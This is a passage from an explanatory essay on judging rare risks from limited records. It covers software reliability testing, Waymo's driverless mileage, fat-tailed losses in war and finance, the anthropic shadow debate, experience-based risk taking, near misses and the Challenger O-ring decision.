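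Engineers don't rely on testing alone. They also check the design, keep the design simple, prove mathematically that parts of the program do what they should, and reuse methods that have worked before. In the two-hypothesis example, this evidence changes the starting probability of a fault. If a careful inspection lowered that probability from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the expected failure rate after 1,000 clean uses would be about 1.4 per million. Without the inspection, it would take more than 5,000 clean uses to reach the same rate.

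Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in principle but doubted that it could justify figures like 10⁻⁹. A proof applies to a formal description of the program, which may not match the real world, and a good development method usually has a short record. If a method has worked ten times out of ten, Laplace's formula still gives a one in twelve chance that the eleventh product falls short. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini didn't deny that extremely reliable software exists, but they argued that nobody could have known the switches were this reliable before they had been in use for a long time.

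Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and found the basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had allowed enormous amounts of simulated testing, so the number of hours mattered less. The larger doubts were now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the results could recognise a wrong one. They rejected a claim that other writers had attributed to them, that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. The limit depends on the system, since a reactor's protection system may need only a few lines of code, while air traffic control requires a huge network of interacting programs.

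They also came to put more weight on the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no relevant faults at all. Good design practice is evidence that a program has no such faults, but it doesn't directly support any particular failure rate. The distinction matters most for a system that will run for decades, because even a very small failure rate adds up over that time, while a program with no relevant faults won't fail however long it runs.

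An alternative is to rely less on the software. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that required better protection also had to have separate safety mechanisms. This seems the most sensible response where possible, because engineers can test for a failure rate of one in 10,000 in a reasonable time.

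### Have driverless cars driven far enough?

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover that distance without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before putting them on the market.

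Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has now driven almost exactly that far, with paying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five American urban areas.

This does not settle whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. RAND's 275 million miles applies only to a fleet that has had no deaths. Waymo includes deaths in its crash figures but does not report them separately, explaining that it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would have about three deaths over this distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have one or none about 20 percent of the time. After one failure, the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the required distance grows from 275 million to about 435 million miles. These figures are rough because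 the national rate covers rural roads and motorways, while Waymo makes its comparisons on city streets.

The evidence on lesser crashes is much stronger, because there are many more of them to count. Waymo estimates that human drivers in those areas would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance, compared with about 180 for its own cars, or 82 percent fewer. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 58 and 3. Luck cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, because the 95 percent upper limit on the fleet's expected number of these serious crashes is about eight.

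Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the underlying data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, provides some independent support. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

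IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. The good record therefore applies to Waymo, which chose to publish the data needed to check it, and not to driverless cars in general.

Fewer serious injuries are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since the same kinds of collision usually cause both. That link may not hold for a new kind of driver. A computer might avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that causes only fatal ones, which a count of minor crashes would miss. Waymo partly addresses this with other evidence. In its simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The company also says that it decides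 whether to release new software based on a "safety case", a structured argument from the design and test results, and uses the road record as a check afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini discussed the same combination of design evidence and experience, and it has the same weakness here, since a simulation can only include crashes that somebody thought to simulate.

### What the sums take for granted

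These calculations all assume that the trials are independent. If a tester runs the same 10 cases 30 times each on a program that always gives the same answer to the same input, she gets 300 clean results but learns only as much as she would from 10, so her upper limit is 26 percent, not 1 percent. A fleet of cars has a milder version of this problem. A thousand cars running the same software through the same sunny week cover many miles but few different situations. A fault triggered by a rare kind of road sign could also affect all of them on the same day.

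They also assume that the system stays the same. Strictly speaking, each software update creates a new system whose record begins at zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, and they see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because dividing them up would leave too few for each. If it had made ten releases of equal mileage, the latest would have about 27 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 100 injury crashes, which is enough for a comparison, but only about six crashes with serious injuries and probably no deaths. Combining the releases is reasonable if each is at least as safe as the last, but the combined record can't show that.

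A stable overall figure doesn't show that the newest software is as safe as earlier versions. Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries in its data through March, when it had driven just over 220 million miles, and 95 percent fewer in its data through June. Most of the miles behind the two figures are the same, so a moderate change in the newest software's safety would barely have changed the overall figure.

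For a past record to predict future failures, the conditions also have to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody had a good way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Waymo's cities get no appreciable snow, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about how its cars would handle a blizzard. The record is even less useful if the process behind the danger changes. And when losses have a fat tail, the number of past failures doesn't show how large a failure could be.

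Finally, the upper limit of 3/n assumes that testers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n, and if they catch one in ten, 300 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 10 percent. A surgeon whose patients take their complications to another hospital may have a perfect record for years. When self-driving cars are compared with human drivers, the problem mostly affects the human data, because drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes, and Waymo has to adjust its benchmark for this. Crashes are at least hard to overlook, but when a program's wrong answers look just like right ones, as a language model's often do, testers may not know what fraction of the failures they are catching, and without that fraction they can't calculate the upper limit.

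## Why do recent data understate rare catastrophes?

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often something fails, but not on how much damage one failure can do. To estimate the damage, people usually average past losses or look up the worst one. Both figures tend to be too low when losses have a fat tail. They can also mislead if the process behind the losses has changed. Some researchers add that the worst catastrophes would leave nobody to record them.

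### An average that most samples miss

The *Pareto distribution* is a standard model of fat-tailed losses. In one example, every loss is at least 1 (say, $1 million) and the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^(−1.1), so a loss ten times larger is about 12.6 times rarer. The true average loss is the exponent divided by the exponent minus one, or 1.1/0.1 = 11.

| Size of loss | Share of losses that are larger | Share of the true average due to those losses |
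|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9% | 79% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.004% | 40% |

Suppose an analyst has records of 1,000 such losses. About one loss in 1,000 exceeds 530, so the largest on record is typically around that size (half the time, it is between about 400 and 1,700). Losses above 530 account for 53 percent of the true average, but the analyst has typically seen one or none of them, or perhaps a few. The average of 1,000 losses is typically about 6, and roughly nine samples in ten have an average below the true average of 11. The remaining one in ten contains a huge loss, and its average may be far above 11.

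Collecting more data reduces the shortfall very slowly. To halve the typical shortfall here, the analyst would need about 2,000 times as many losses, whereas halving the typical error in an estimate of people's average height takes only four times as many people. Taleb likewise writes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that rare events determine the average and take a lot of data to show up. He notes that in some distributions of the "80/20" kind, 92 percent of observations fall below the true average, close to the 93 percent in the example used here.

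The worst loss on record is also a poor guide to the worst possible. If a process is stable and its results are independent, the next 1,000 results have an even chance of breaking the record set by the last 1,000. A new height record would probably beat the old one by a few centimetres. But in the Pareto example, the first loss to break the record would average 11 times the old record, and half the time it would be at least 1.9 times that record.

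Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, imagines in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) that Americans' heights follow a fat-tailed distribution of this type but still average 1.7 metres. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone measuring them in random order would meet one tiny person after another and conclude that the average was well below 1.7 metres.

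### The shadow mean

One remedy is to estimate the shape of the tail from the data, then calculate the average implied by that shape, including events that have not happened yet. Cirillo and Taleb (2015) did this for war in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, using 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. They scaled the death tolls to the world population of 2015.

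The estimated exponent was about 0.63. An exponent of 1 or less implies an infinite average, which is impossible here because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore used a logarithm to rescale the death counts so that the limit of 7.2 billion moved to infinity while much smaller numbers hardly changed. They fitted the tail on the new scale, converted the result back, and calculated an average that takes the limit into account. They call it the *shadow mean* because it is not visible in the data.

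For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths after scaling, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. The shadow mean is 2.9 times the recorded average if the cutoff is 50,000 deaths, and 1.9 times if it is a million. Historians' figures for old wars are very uncertain. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China supposedly killed 13 million people, but the true number could be a tenth of that. To test whether such problems mattered, Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, and repeated this 100,000 times. In more than 99 percent of these trials, the tail was still fat enough to imply an infinite average.

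The recorded average is probably too low, but nobody can say precisely by how much. The shadow mean corrects for an obvious omission, though reporting it as a single figure hides much of its uncertainty. No recorded conflict killed more than 19 percent of the people then alive, so the calculation assumes that the same pattern continues through wars far worse than any known. Small errors in the exponent can also change the result greatly. In the Pareto example, an analyst with 1,000 losses could estimate the exponent to within about 0.07 either way, but an exponent of 1.17 implies an average of about 7, while 1.03 implies an average above 30.

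### When the process changes

Even a perfect estimate of the tail describes only the process that produced the data. The US economy was unusually steady between about 1984 and 2007, a period economists called the Great Moderation. Quarterly growth varied roughly half as much as in earlier decades, and the two recessions were short and mild. In a 2004 speech titled "The Great Moderation", Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued that better monetary policy was probably an important cause. Four years later, the banking system nearly collapsed, and by October 2009 one in ten American workers was unemployed.

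Steady growth made lending look safe, so households and banks took on more debt, which helped bring that growth to an end. Mortgage lenders relied on data from decades in which house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide. By the time prices did fall, the debt had made the economy far more vulnerable than it was when most of those data were collected.

At the end of 2007, a bank had 92 quarters of data, enough for a good estimate of how much growth varied during the calm. But those quarters covered only one calm, which had lasted 23 years. By the rule of three, 23 years without a break are consistent with a chance of up to 13 percent that the calm will end in any given year. The data also contained almost no information about what would follow the calm.

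It can be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether the underlying process changed. As Clauset points out, a fat-tailed process can produce long fluctuations that look like trends without changing at all. The 2008 crisis may have been the start of a new regime or a rare result of the old one. This matters for forecasts because a return to calm is reassuring only if something has made another crisis less likely.

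### The anthropic shadow

A third possible source of error is that no human record can include an event that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes potentially fatal events look rarer than they are. Their example is a volcanic eruption so large that humanity has only a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of such an eruption in a million years. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption, which people survive on 50 planets, and the other 500 have none. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still have people, or 9.1 percent, have an eruption in their past, although the true risk is 5.5 times as high.

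The deadlier the event, the larger this gap becomes. For an event that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record. They mainly discuss natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, that scientists assess from traces on Earth. Other evidence can avoid the problem. For instance, astronomers can count asteroids directly, and that count doesn't depend on whether one hit Earth in the past.

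Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts the arithmetic, which shows what survivors will probably see if the risk is 50 percent. But he argues that survivors need to work out the risk from what they see, and that they have to count their own survival as part of the evidence.

Suppose people have survived 11 periods of a million years each and find traces of one eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11 or 1 in 2.

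- Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11.
- Among survivors, finding exactly one past eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
- Together, these facts favour 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1.

Getting one head in 11 coin tosses would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance by exactly the same amount. The deadliness of the eruptions doesn't affect the final answer, so the survivors can use the frequency they observe. However, 11 periods are too few for a precise estimate.

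The disagreement is about whether our survival is evidence that catastrophes are rare, given that only survivors can ask. Those who believe in the anthropic shadow compare humanity to someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only large fish, so she can't infer from her catch how many small ones are in the pond. Thomas replies that this is true only because the size of the holes is unrelated to the fish in the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish there, the large holes would be evidence that the pond had no small fish. Similarly, long survival is more likely on a planet where eruptions are rare, so it is evidence that they are rare.

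Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who has studied Earth's history and would still exist if an eruption had wiped out humanity. Jill can clearly treat human survival as evidence of low risk. A human with the same information differs from her only in knowing "I am the human" instead of "I am the Martian", and he sees no reason for that to change the estimate of volcanic risk.

Thomas applies the same reasoning to human extinction from natural causes. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the annual extinction risk is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worried that such figures might mislead if a species needs a very long time to become able to study its own past. Thomas answers that surviving for that long is itself evidence of low risk.

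He admits that his argument depends on a disputed question about how people should reason when they don't yet know who or where they are. His argument still seems convincing, and it explains why ordinary survivorship bias is different. An investor who looks only at the 364 perfect players in Yudkowsky's bet has picked them because they won, but nobody picked Earth out of a group of planets because its people had survived.

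Even if we reject the anthropic shadow, a survival record can be too short to rule out a very high risk. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If every year counts in full, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.7 percent on the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war.

### Has war become less deadly?

Fat tails and regime change are central to a long dispute over war. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker described a long decline in violence, including the "long peace" among great powers and developed countries since 1945. Taleb replied that the long peace is a statistical illusion. Pinker writes in *Fooled by Belligerence* that Taleb called the book's thesis "identical" to Bernanke's ideas about economic moderation.

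Pinker rejects the comparison. He says he was describing the past and never claimed that a major war had become impossible. Wars between great powers had fallen almost to zero, and he doubts this was luck, because much else had changed. Countries had cut conscription and spent a smaller share of their income on their armed forces. Developed countries no longer planned wars against one another, and conquest of territory had nearly vanished. He wrote this around 2012, before Russia annexed Crimea and later launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so his point about conquest now looks weaker.

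Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, so a gap of 60 years is unremarkable. If such wars occur at random at that rate, the chance of none in 60 years is about 52 percent. When they scaled deaths to the 2015 population, the average gap fell to 35 years, which reduces the chance of a 60-year gap to about 18 percent. This weakens their argument, but it is still not strong evidence that the rate has changed. They also found no trend in the number of large conflicts since 1500.

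Taleb's follow-up note, *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, tested the apparent decline in war after 1945. Any series that starts with its worst event will probably seem to decline, so Taleb simulated 100,000 histories that each began with a war as deadly as the Second World War and continued at random. The real decline was well within the range of the simulated trends. But the test would miss many real improvements, because the simulated trends varied so widely that a decline would have to be about four times as steep as the real one to stand out.

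Clauset used a narrower dataset, 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and counted only deaths in battle. He called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, which meant at least 26,625 deaths. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he kept each war's starting year but gave it a size drawn at random from all 95. He simulated many histories this way, and about 62 percent of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

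Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, estimates that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years, counting from the end of his data in 2003, before chance became an implausible explanation for it. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. If nothing has changed, his model gives a 43 percent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within a century.

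The 62 percent figure is high partly because he counted a quiet period anywhere in the simulated history, whereas many people had reasons to single out 1945, such as nuclear weapons and the United Nations. At the average rate for the whole record, about 8.5 large wars would begin in any particular 64 years, and a rough calculation gives a 15 percent chance of five or fewer. That is still above the usual 5 percent threshold, so it does not prove that the rate changed, but it makes a change easier to believe.

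Clauset says his result doesn't detract from the proposed explanations for the long peace, such as alliances and the spread of democracy, but it does limit how large their effect can have been. He told the magazine Nautilus that a model with more information, including who was fighting and why, might shorten the 100 to 140 years. Pinker relies on this kind of evidence, which a count of deaths leaves out.

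Other researchers have found signs of a change in similar data. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) looked for a date when the pattern of battle deaths shifted. They used wars of all sizes instead of concentrating on the deadliest, and concluded that the series was less stable than earlier researchers had claimed. In *On the decline of war*, Spagat and van Weezel repeated Clauset's test with deaths per 100,000 people worldwide. In their summary on the website HumanProgress, they say that war has declined.

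How deadly a war appears depends heavily on whether deaths are counted in total or per head. A war that killed a million people in the early 1940s killed about 43 in every 100,000 people alive, while the same number of deaths in 2015 would have been about 14 in every 100,000. Clauset objects that dividing by world population makes violence seem to fall just because there are more people. It also implies that if Canada's population doubled, a war in Yemen would become deadlier. The objection is a good one if the question is how states produce wars, but Spagat and van Weezel want to know how likely a randomly chosen person is to die in a war, which requires deaths per head.

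Taleb's side sometimes claims more than its evidence supports. Cirillo and Taleb wrote in 2015 that the data neither support nor contradict a structural change. *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, their later paper for a Nobel symposium, calls the theses of a long peace and a drop in violence "statistically invalid". The first statement is easier to defend, because the risk of war could easily have fallen without the change yet being visible in the death tolls.

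Pinker and Taleb may also disagree less than their tone suggests. Pinker accepts that wars could have become less likely while the worst possible war became more destructive. In that case, a long peace would be evidence that war has become less likely, but not that the next war would be small. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, trace the size of the largest wars to escalation, so part of the danger depends on whether states can stop a war once it has begun.

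### When recent data are a good guide

Recent data predict the future well when no single event can dominate the total, the process is stable, and there are many independent cases. Suppose a country has about 40,000 road deaths a year. Each crash kills at most a few dozen people, and most crashes are unrelated. If driving conditions stay the same, chance alone should change next year's total by only about 1 percent, so last year's number is a very good forecast.

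The conditions behind past data can change. In the United States, road deaths rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 43,000 in 2021, as driving habits changed during the pandemic. A prediction that deaths would stay at their 2019 level would have missed an increase of almost a fifth. That is a serious error, but much smaller than the errors possible with war or financial crises, because yearly road deaths have a thin tail.

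A simple check for fat tails is to divide the largest observation by the total and see whether this share shrinks towards zero as more data arrive. Among 1,000 people, the tallest accounts for little more than 0.1 percent of the total height. In the Pareto example, the largest of 1,000 losses typically accounts for about 12 percent of the total. Cirillo and Taleb ran a version of this check on their 2,000 years of war data and found that the share did not settle towards zero.

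The check can reveal a fat tail but can't rule one out. If people applied it to the 1,000 days of feeding in Taleb's turkey example, no day would stand out. To trust a record with no large losses, people also need a reason to think that such losses are impossible or very unlikely. For car crashes, one such reason is that each car holds a limited number of people.

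## Why does repeated success make people less careful?

People who have worked for years without an accident usually judge the danger by that experience. In experiments, people who learn about a risk from experience accept gambles that they would often refuse if someone told them the odds. They also tend to count a narrow escape as a success, so they take more risk right after an event that should have worried them.

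### Learning the odds from experience

For *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered 100 students in Israel a series of choices between two options. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each press showed one result drawn at random from that button's option. They could press as often as they liked before choosing one option to play once for real money. The table shows how many students took the gamble in four of the six problems.

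| Choice (in points) | Rare result | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after pressing buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or a certain gain of 3 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or a certain gain of 3 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or a certain loss of 3 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |

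In each case, the students who pressed buttons acted as if the rare result was less likely than it really was. Those who read the odds gave it more weight, usually too much. Psychologists call this difference the *description-experience gap*. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

Many of the button-pressers had never seen the rare result. They typically pressed 15 times, or about seven times per button, and a result with a 10 percent chance doesn't appear in seven tries 48 percent of the time. By the exact version of the rule of three, seven tries without a loss are consistent with a loss rate of up to 35 percent. In the first problem in the table, 12 of the 25 students saw the big loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Students also relied more on their later draws.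 The second half of the draws predicted 75 percent of their choices, and the first half predicted 59 percent.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that small samples explain almost the whole gap. When they reanalysed the data using the frequencies each student had seen, the choices looked much like those of people who had read the odds. They also asked 46 other students to estimate the odds after pressing the buttons. The estimates were typically within about six percentage points of what the students had seen. The students judged their evidence well but stopped collecting it too early.

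A later paper, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, supports most of this. It combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap was about 20 percentage points when people chose between a gamble and a certain result, and much smaller when both options were gambles. In 36 percent of trials, people decided before they had seen every possible result. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but not the only one. Among trials in which people had seen roughly the true frequencies, a gap remained in five of the six problems that could be checked.

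These gambles were for pennies, and the rare results were far more common than real disasters. But the sampling problem gets worse as events become rarer. If a certain kind of accident happens at a plant once in 1,000 years on average, 96 percent of people who work at such a plant for 40 years will never see one.

Experience can also make people too careful. Hertwig and Wulff, in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, describe the "hot-stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided even cold ones. Reading about a risk can also make it seem larger than it is. Between 2 and 16 in 10,000 children have a seizure after the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella, and a parent who reads this may worry too much. At the lower rate, a doctor would have to give about 23,000 doses to be 99 percent sure of seeing even one case.

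People often give more weight to their own experience than to a warning, especially if the warning comes after a run of safe results. Hertwig and Wulff suggest this is one reason nearly 800,000 people live in the danger zone around Mount Vesuvius. Volcanologists have warned them and the authorities have offered them money to move, but the volcano has not erupted since 1944.

### Floods and levees

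People who have experienced small disasters may also underestimate large ones. In a 1962 study that Yudkowsky quotes, the geographer Robert Kates found that people who lived on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". The floods they remembered seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about, and that limit is much too low for a process with a fat tail.

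Dams and levees can add to the problem by removing the small floods. Burton and co-authors reported in 1978 that people living behind them took fewer precautions and that each remaining flood did much more damage, so the average yearly damage rose. Suppose a river floods a town once every 10 years and each flood does $10 million of damage, an average of $1 million a year. A levee then cuts this to one flood every 100 years. People feel safe and build houses and shops on the low ground, and the next flood does $200 million of damage. The average is now $2 million a year, although most residents will never see a flood.

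The levee may have been worth building despite the higher damage, since the town may have gained more from the new land than it lost. But people who knowingly accepted the risk would probably have bought insurance, and Yudkowsky notes that people refuse flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidises it.

Even a terrible flood changes behaviour only for a while. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of nearly 1,300 settlements in which people kept away from the river after a major flood, but the second generation moved back towards it.

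### Near misses that look like successes

According to Heinrich, Seifert and Then, Kunreuther and colleagues found in 1978 that people who escaped flood damage by luck tended to let their insurance lapse. These people could have taken their narrow escape as a warning. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not. It gives the example of minor blowouts at oil wells in the Gulf of Mexico, where only chance prevented an explosion.

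Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. Each participant read that the mission had succeeded, had narrowly escaped failure, or had failed. Participants rated the manager similarly after a success and a near-miss, but significantly differently after a failure.

In a second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course. Those who also learned about earlier near misses chose the riskier course more often. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, a 2011 report by OHS Online, describes a similar result for floods and hurricanes among both risk professionals and the general public.

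Surviving a danger can give people more reason to worry than to feel safe. Suppose a driver falls asleep and wakes up unhurt on the hard shoulder. She has learned that one such episode didn't kill her, which is slightly reassuring, but also that she falls asleep at the wheel, which is much more important. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants felt safer because they had revised the odds, and found that this did not fully explain the results. Participants felt less at risk without necessarily thinking that a failure had become less likely.

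### The Challenger disaster

NASA had years of near misses before it lost the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Each shuttle had two booster rockets made of stacked segments. At each joint between segments, a pair of rubber rings called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping. On the cold morning of the launch, the rings in one joint failed to seal.

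Engineers recovered the boosters from the sea after each flight and took them apart. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded an O-ring. The design allowed for no erosion, but the crew had come home safely and the flights continued. Seven of the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster damaged the O-rings in these joints.

In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in a memo that a failed joint could kill a shuttle crew. That summer, NASA formally listed the O-ring problem as a reason not to launch, then waived the restriction before every flight.

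On the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers spoke with NASA by phone. The engineers expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F at launch, and cold rubber is slower to fill a gap. On the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, soot had gotten past the first ring. They recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F. NASA's managers objected that gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break. During it, one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then approved the launch over the engineers' objections.

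The engineers had made their case badly. They compared temperatures only among the flights with O-ring damage, so the pattern was hard to see. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of finding damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been well under 1 percent.

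The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that people at NASA disagreed enormously about the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at around 1 in 100 flights, while managers said 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 24 safe flights were too few to show who was right, because even at the engineers' rate, NASA had a 79 percent chance of completing them without a loss. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

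Feynman also criticised officials for using the damage as reassurance. They had argued that the joint had a safety factor of three because gas had eroded a ring only a third of the way to the point of failure. He compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers never meant the beam to crack.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular view that they had knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule. Each time engineers discovered O-ring damage, they investigated it, found an explanation and judged the risk acceptable. At the next review, reviewers treated that amount of damage as normal and checked only whether the latest damage was worse. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which a group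 gradually accepts what its own standards once counted as a fault. Thiokol's engineers had taken part in those earlier judgements, which made it harder for them to convince NASA that the same rings were suddenly too dangerous to fly.

### Was the danger obvious only afterwards?

Yudkowsky thinks that people who tell this story underestimate how much prevention would have required. To save Challenger, he argues, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious as the O-rings, without knowing which one mattered. NASA did have many such warnings. It listed hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which had built the orbiter, said it could not assure NASA that flying was safe with ice on the launch pad, but the ice turned out not to matter.

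*Hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, makes such cases hard to judge fairly. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) based on a real lawsuit. A city had decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge, which could cause a flood if it became blocked. Participants had to call the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10 percent. Among those who knew only what the city had known, 76 percent thought a flood was too unlikely to require precautions. Among those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57 percent called the city negligent. A third group knew about the flood too and was specifically told to avoid hindsight bias, but 56 percent still called the city negligent.

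Anyone who reads about the O-rings today is in the position of the second group, so it helps to look at what people said before the accident. Boisjoly wrote his memo six months earlier, and on the evening before the launch the engineers named the part, explained how cold could make it fail and gave a minimum temperature. They asked only for a delay. NASA had already postponed this launch several times, most recently the day before, because of a faulty hatch handle and then crosswinds. Waiting for warmer weather would also have dealt with the ice.

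Yudkowsky's objection therefore seems weak as a defence of the decision to launch that morning. It is stronger against the claim that NASA should have grounded the shuttles in 1985 to redesign the joint. That would have been very expensive (after the accident, the shuttles stayed on the ground for 32 months), and other problems deserved similar attention. For example, insulating foam kept breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle. Shuttles survived these strikes for years before one led to the loss of Columbia and its crew of seven in 2003.

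Hindsight bias can also make people careless about the next disaster. If the last one seems obvious, they may expect the next one to be obvious too, and take the absence of clear signs as proof of safety. They also learn lessons that are too narrow. After the September 11 attacks, Yudkowsky notes, the US banned box-cutters from aircraft, but people did not learn the broader lesson to prepare for attacks nobody had anticipated.

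### Why prevention goes unrewarded

People who take precautions rarely get credit for them. Taleb argues, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes, that anyone can add up what a precaution costs, but it is hard to tell whether it prevented a disaster or none was coming. In *The Black Swan*, he imagines a legislator who makes locked cockpit doors compulsory just before September 11, 2001. The attacks never happen, the airlines complain about the expense, and the legislator gets no public recognition.

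Suppose a factory manager spends $1 million a year on inspections that lower the yearly chance of a $500 million explosion from 2 percent to 1 percent. The inspections prevent an average of $5 million in losses a year. But the factory has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without an explosion even if it has no inspections, compared with 90 percent if it has them. A new manager who cancels them will probably look just as safe over those ten years while spending $10 million less. This manager's incentive resembles that of a fund manager who earns bonuses by selling insurance against rare events.

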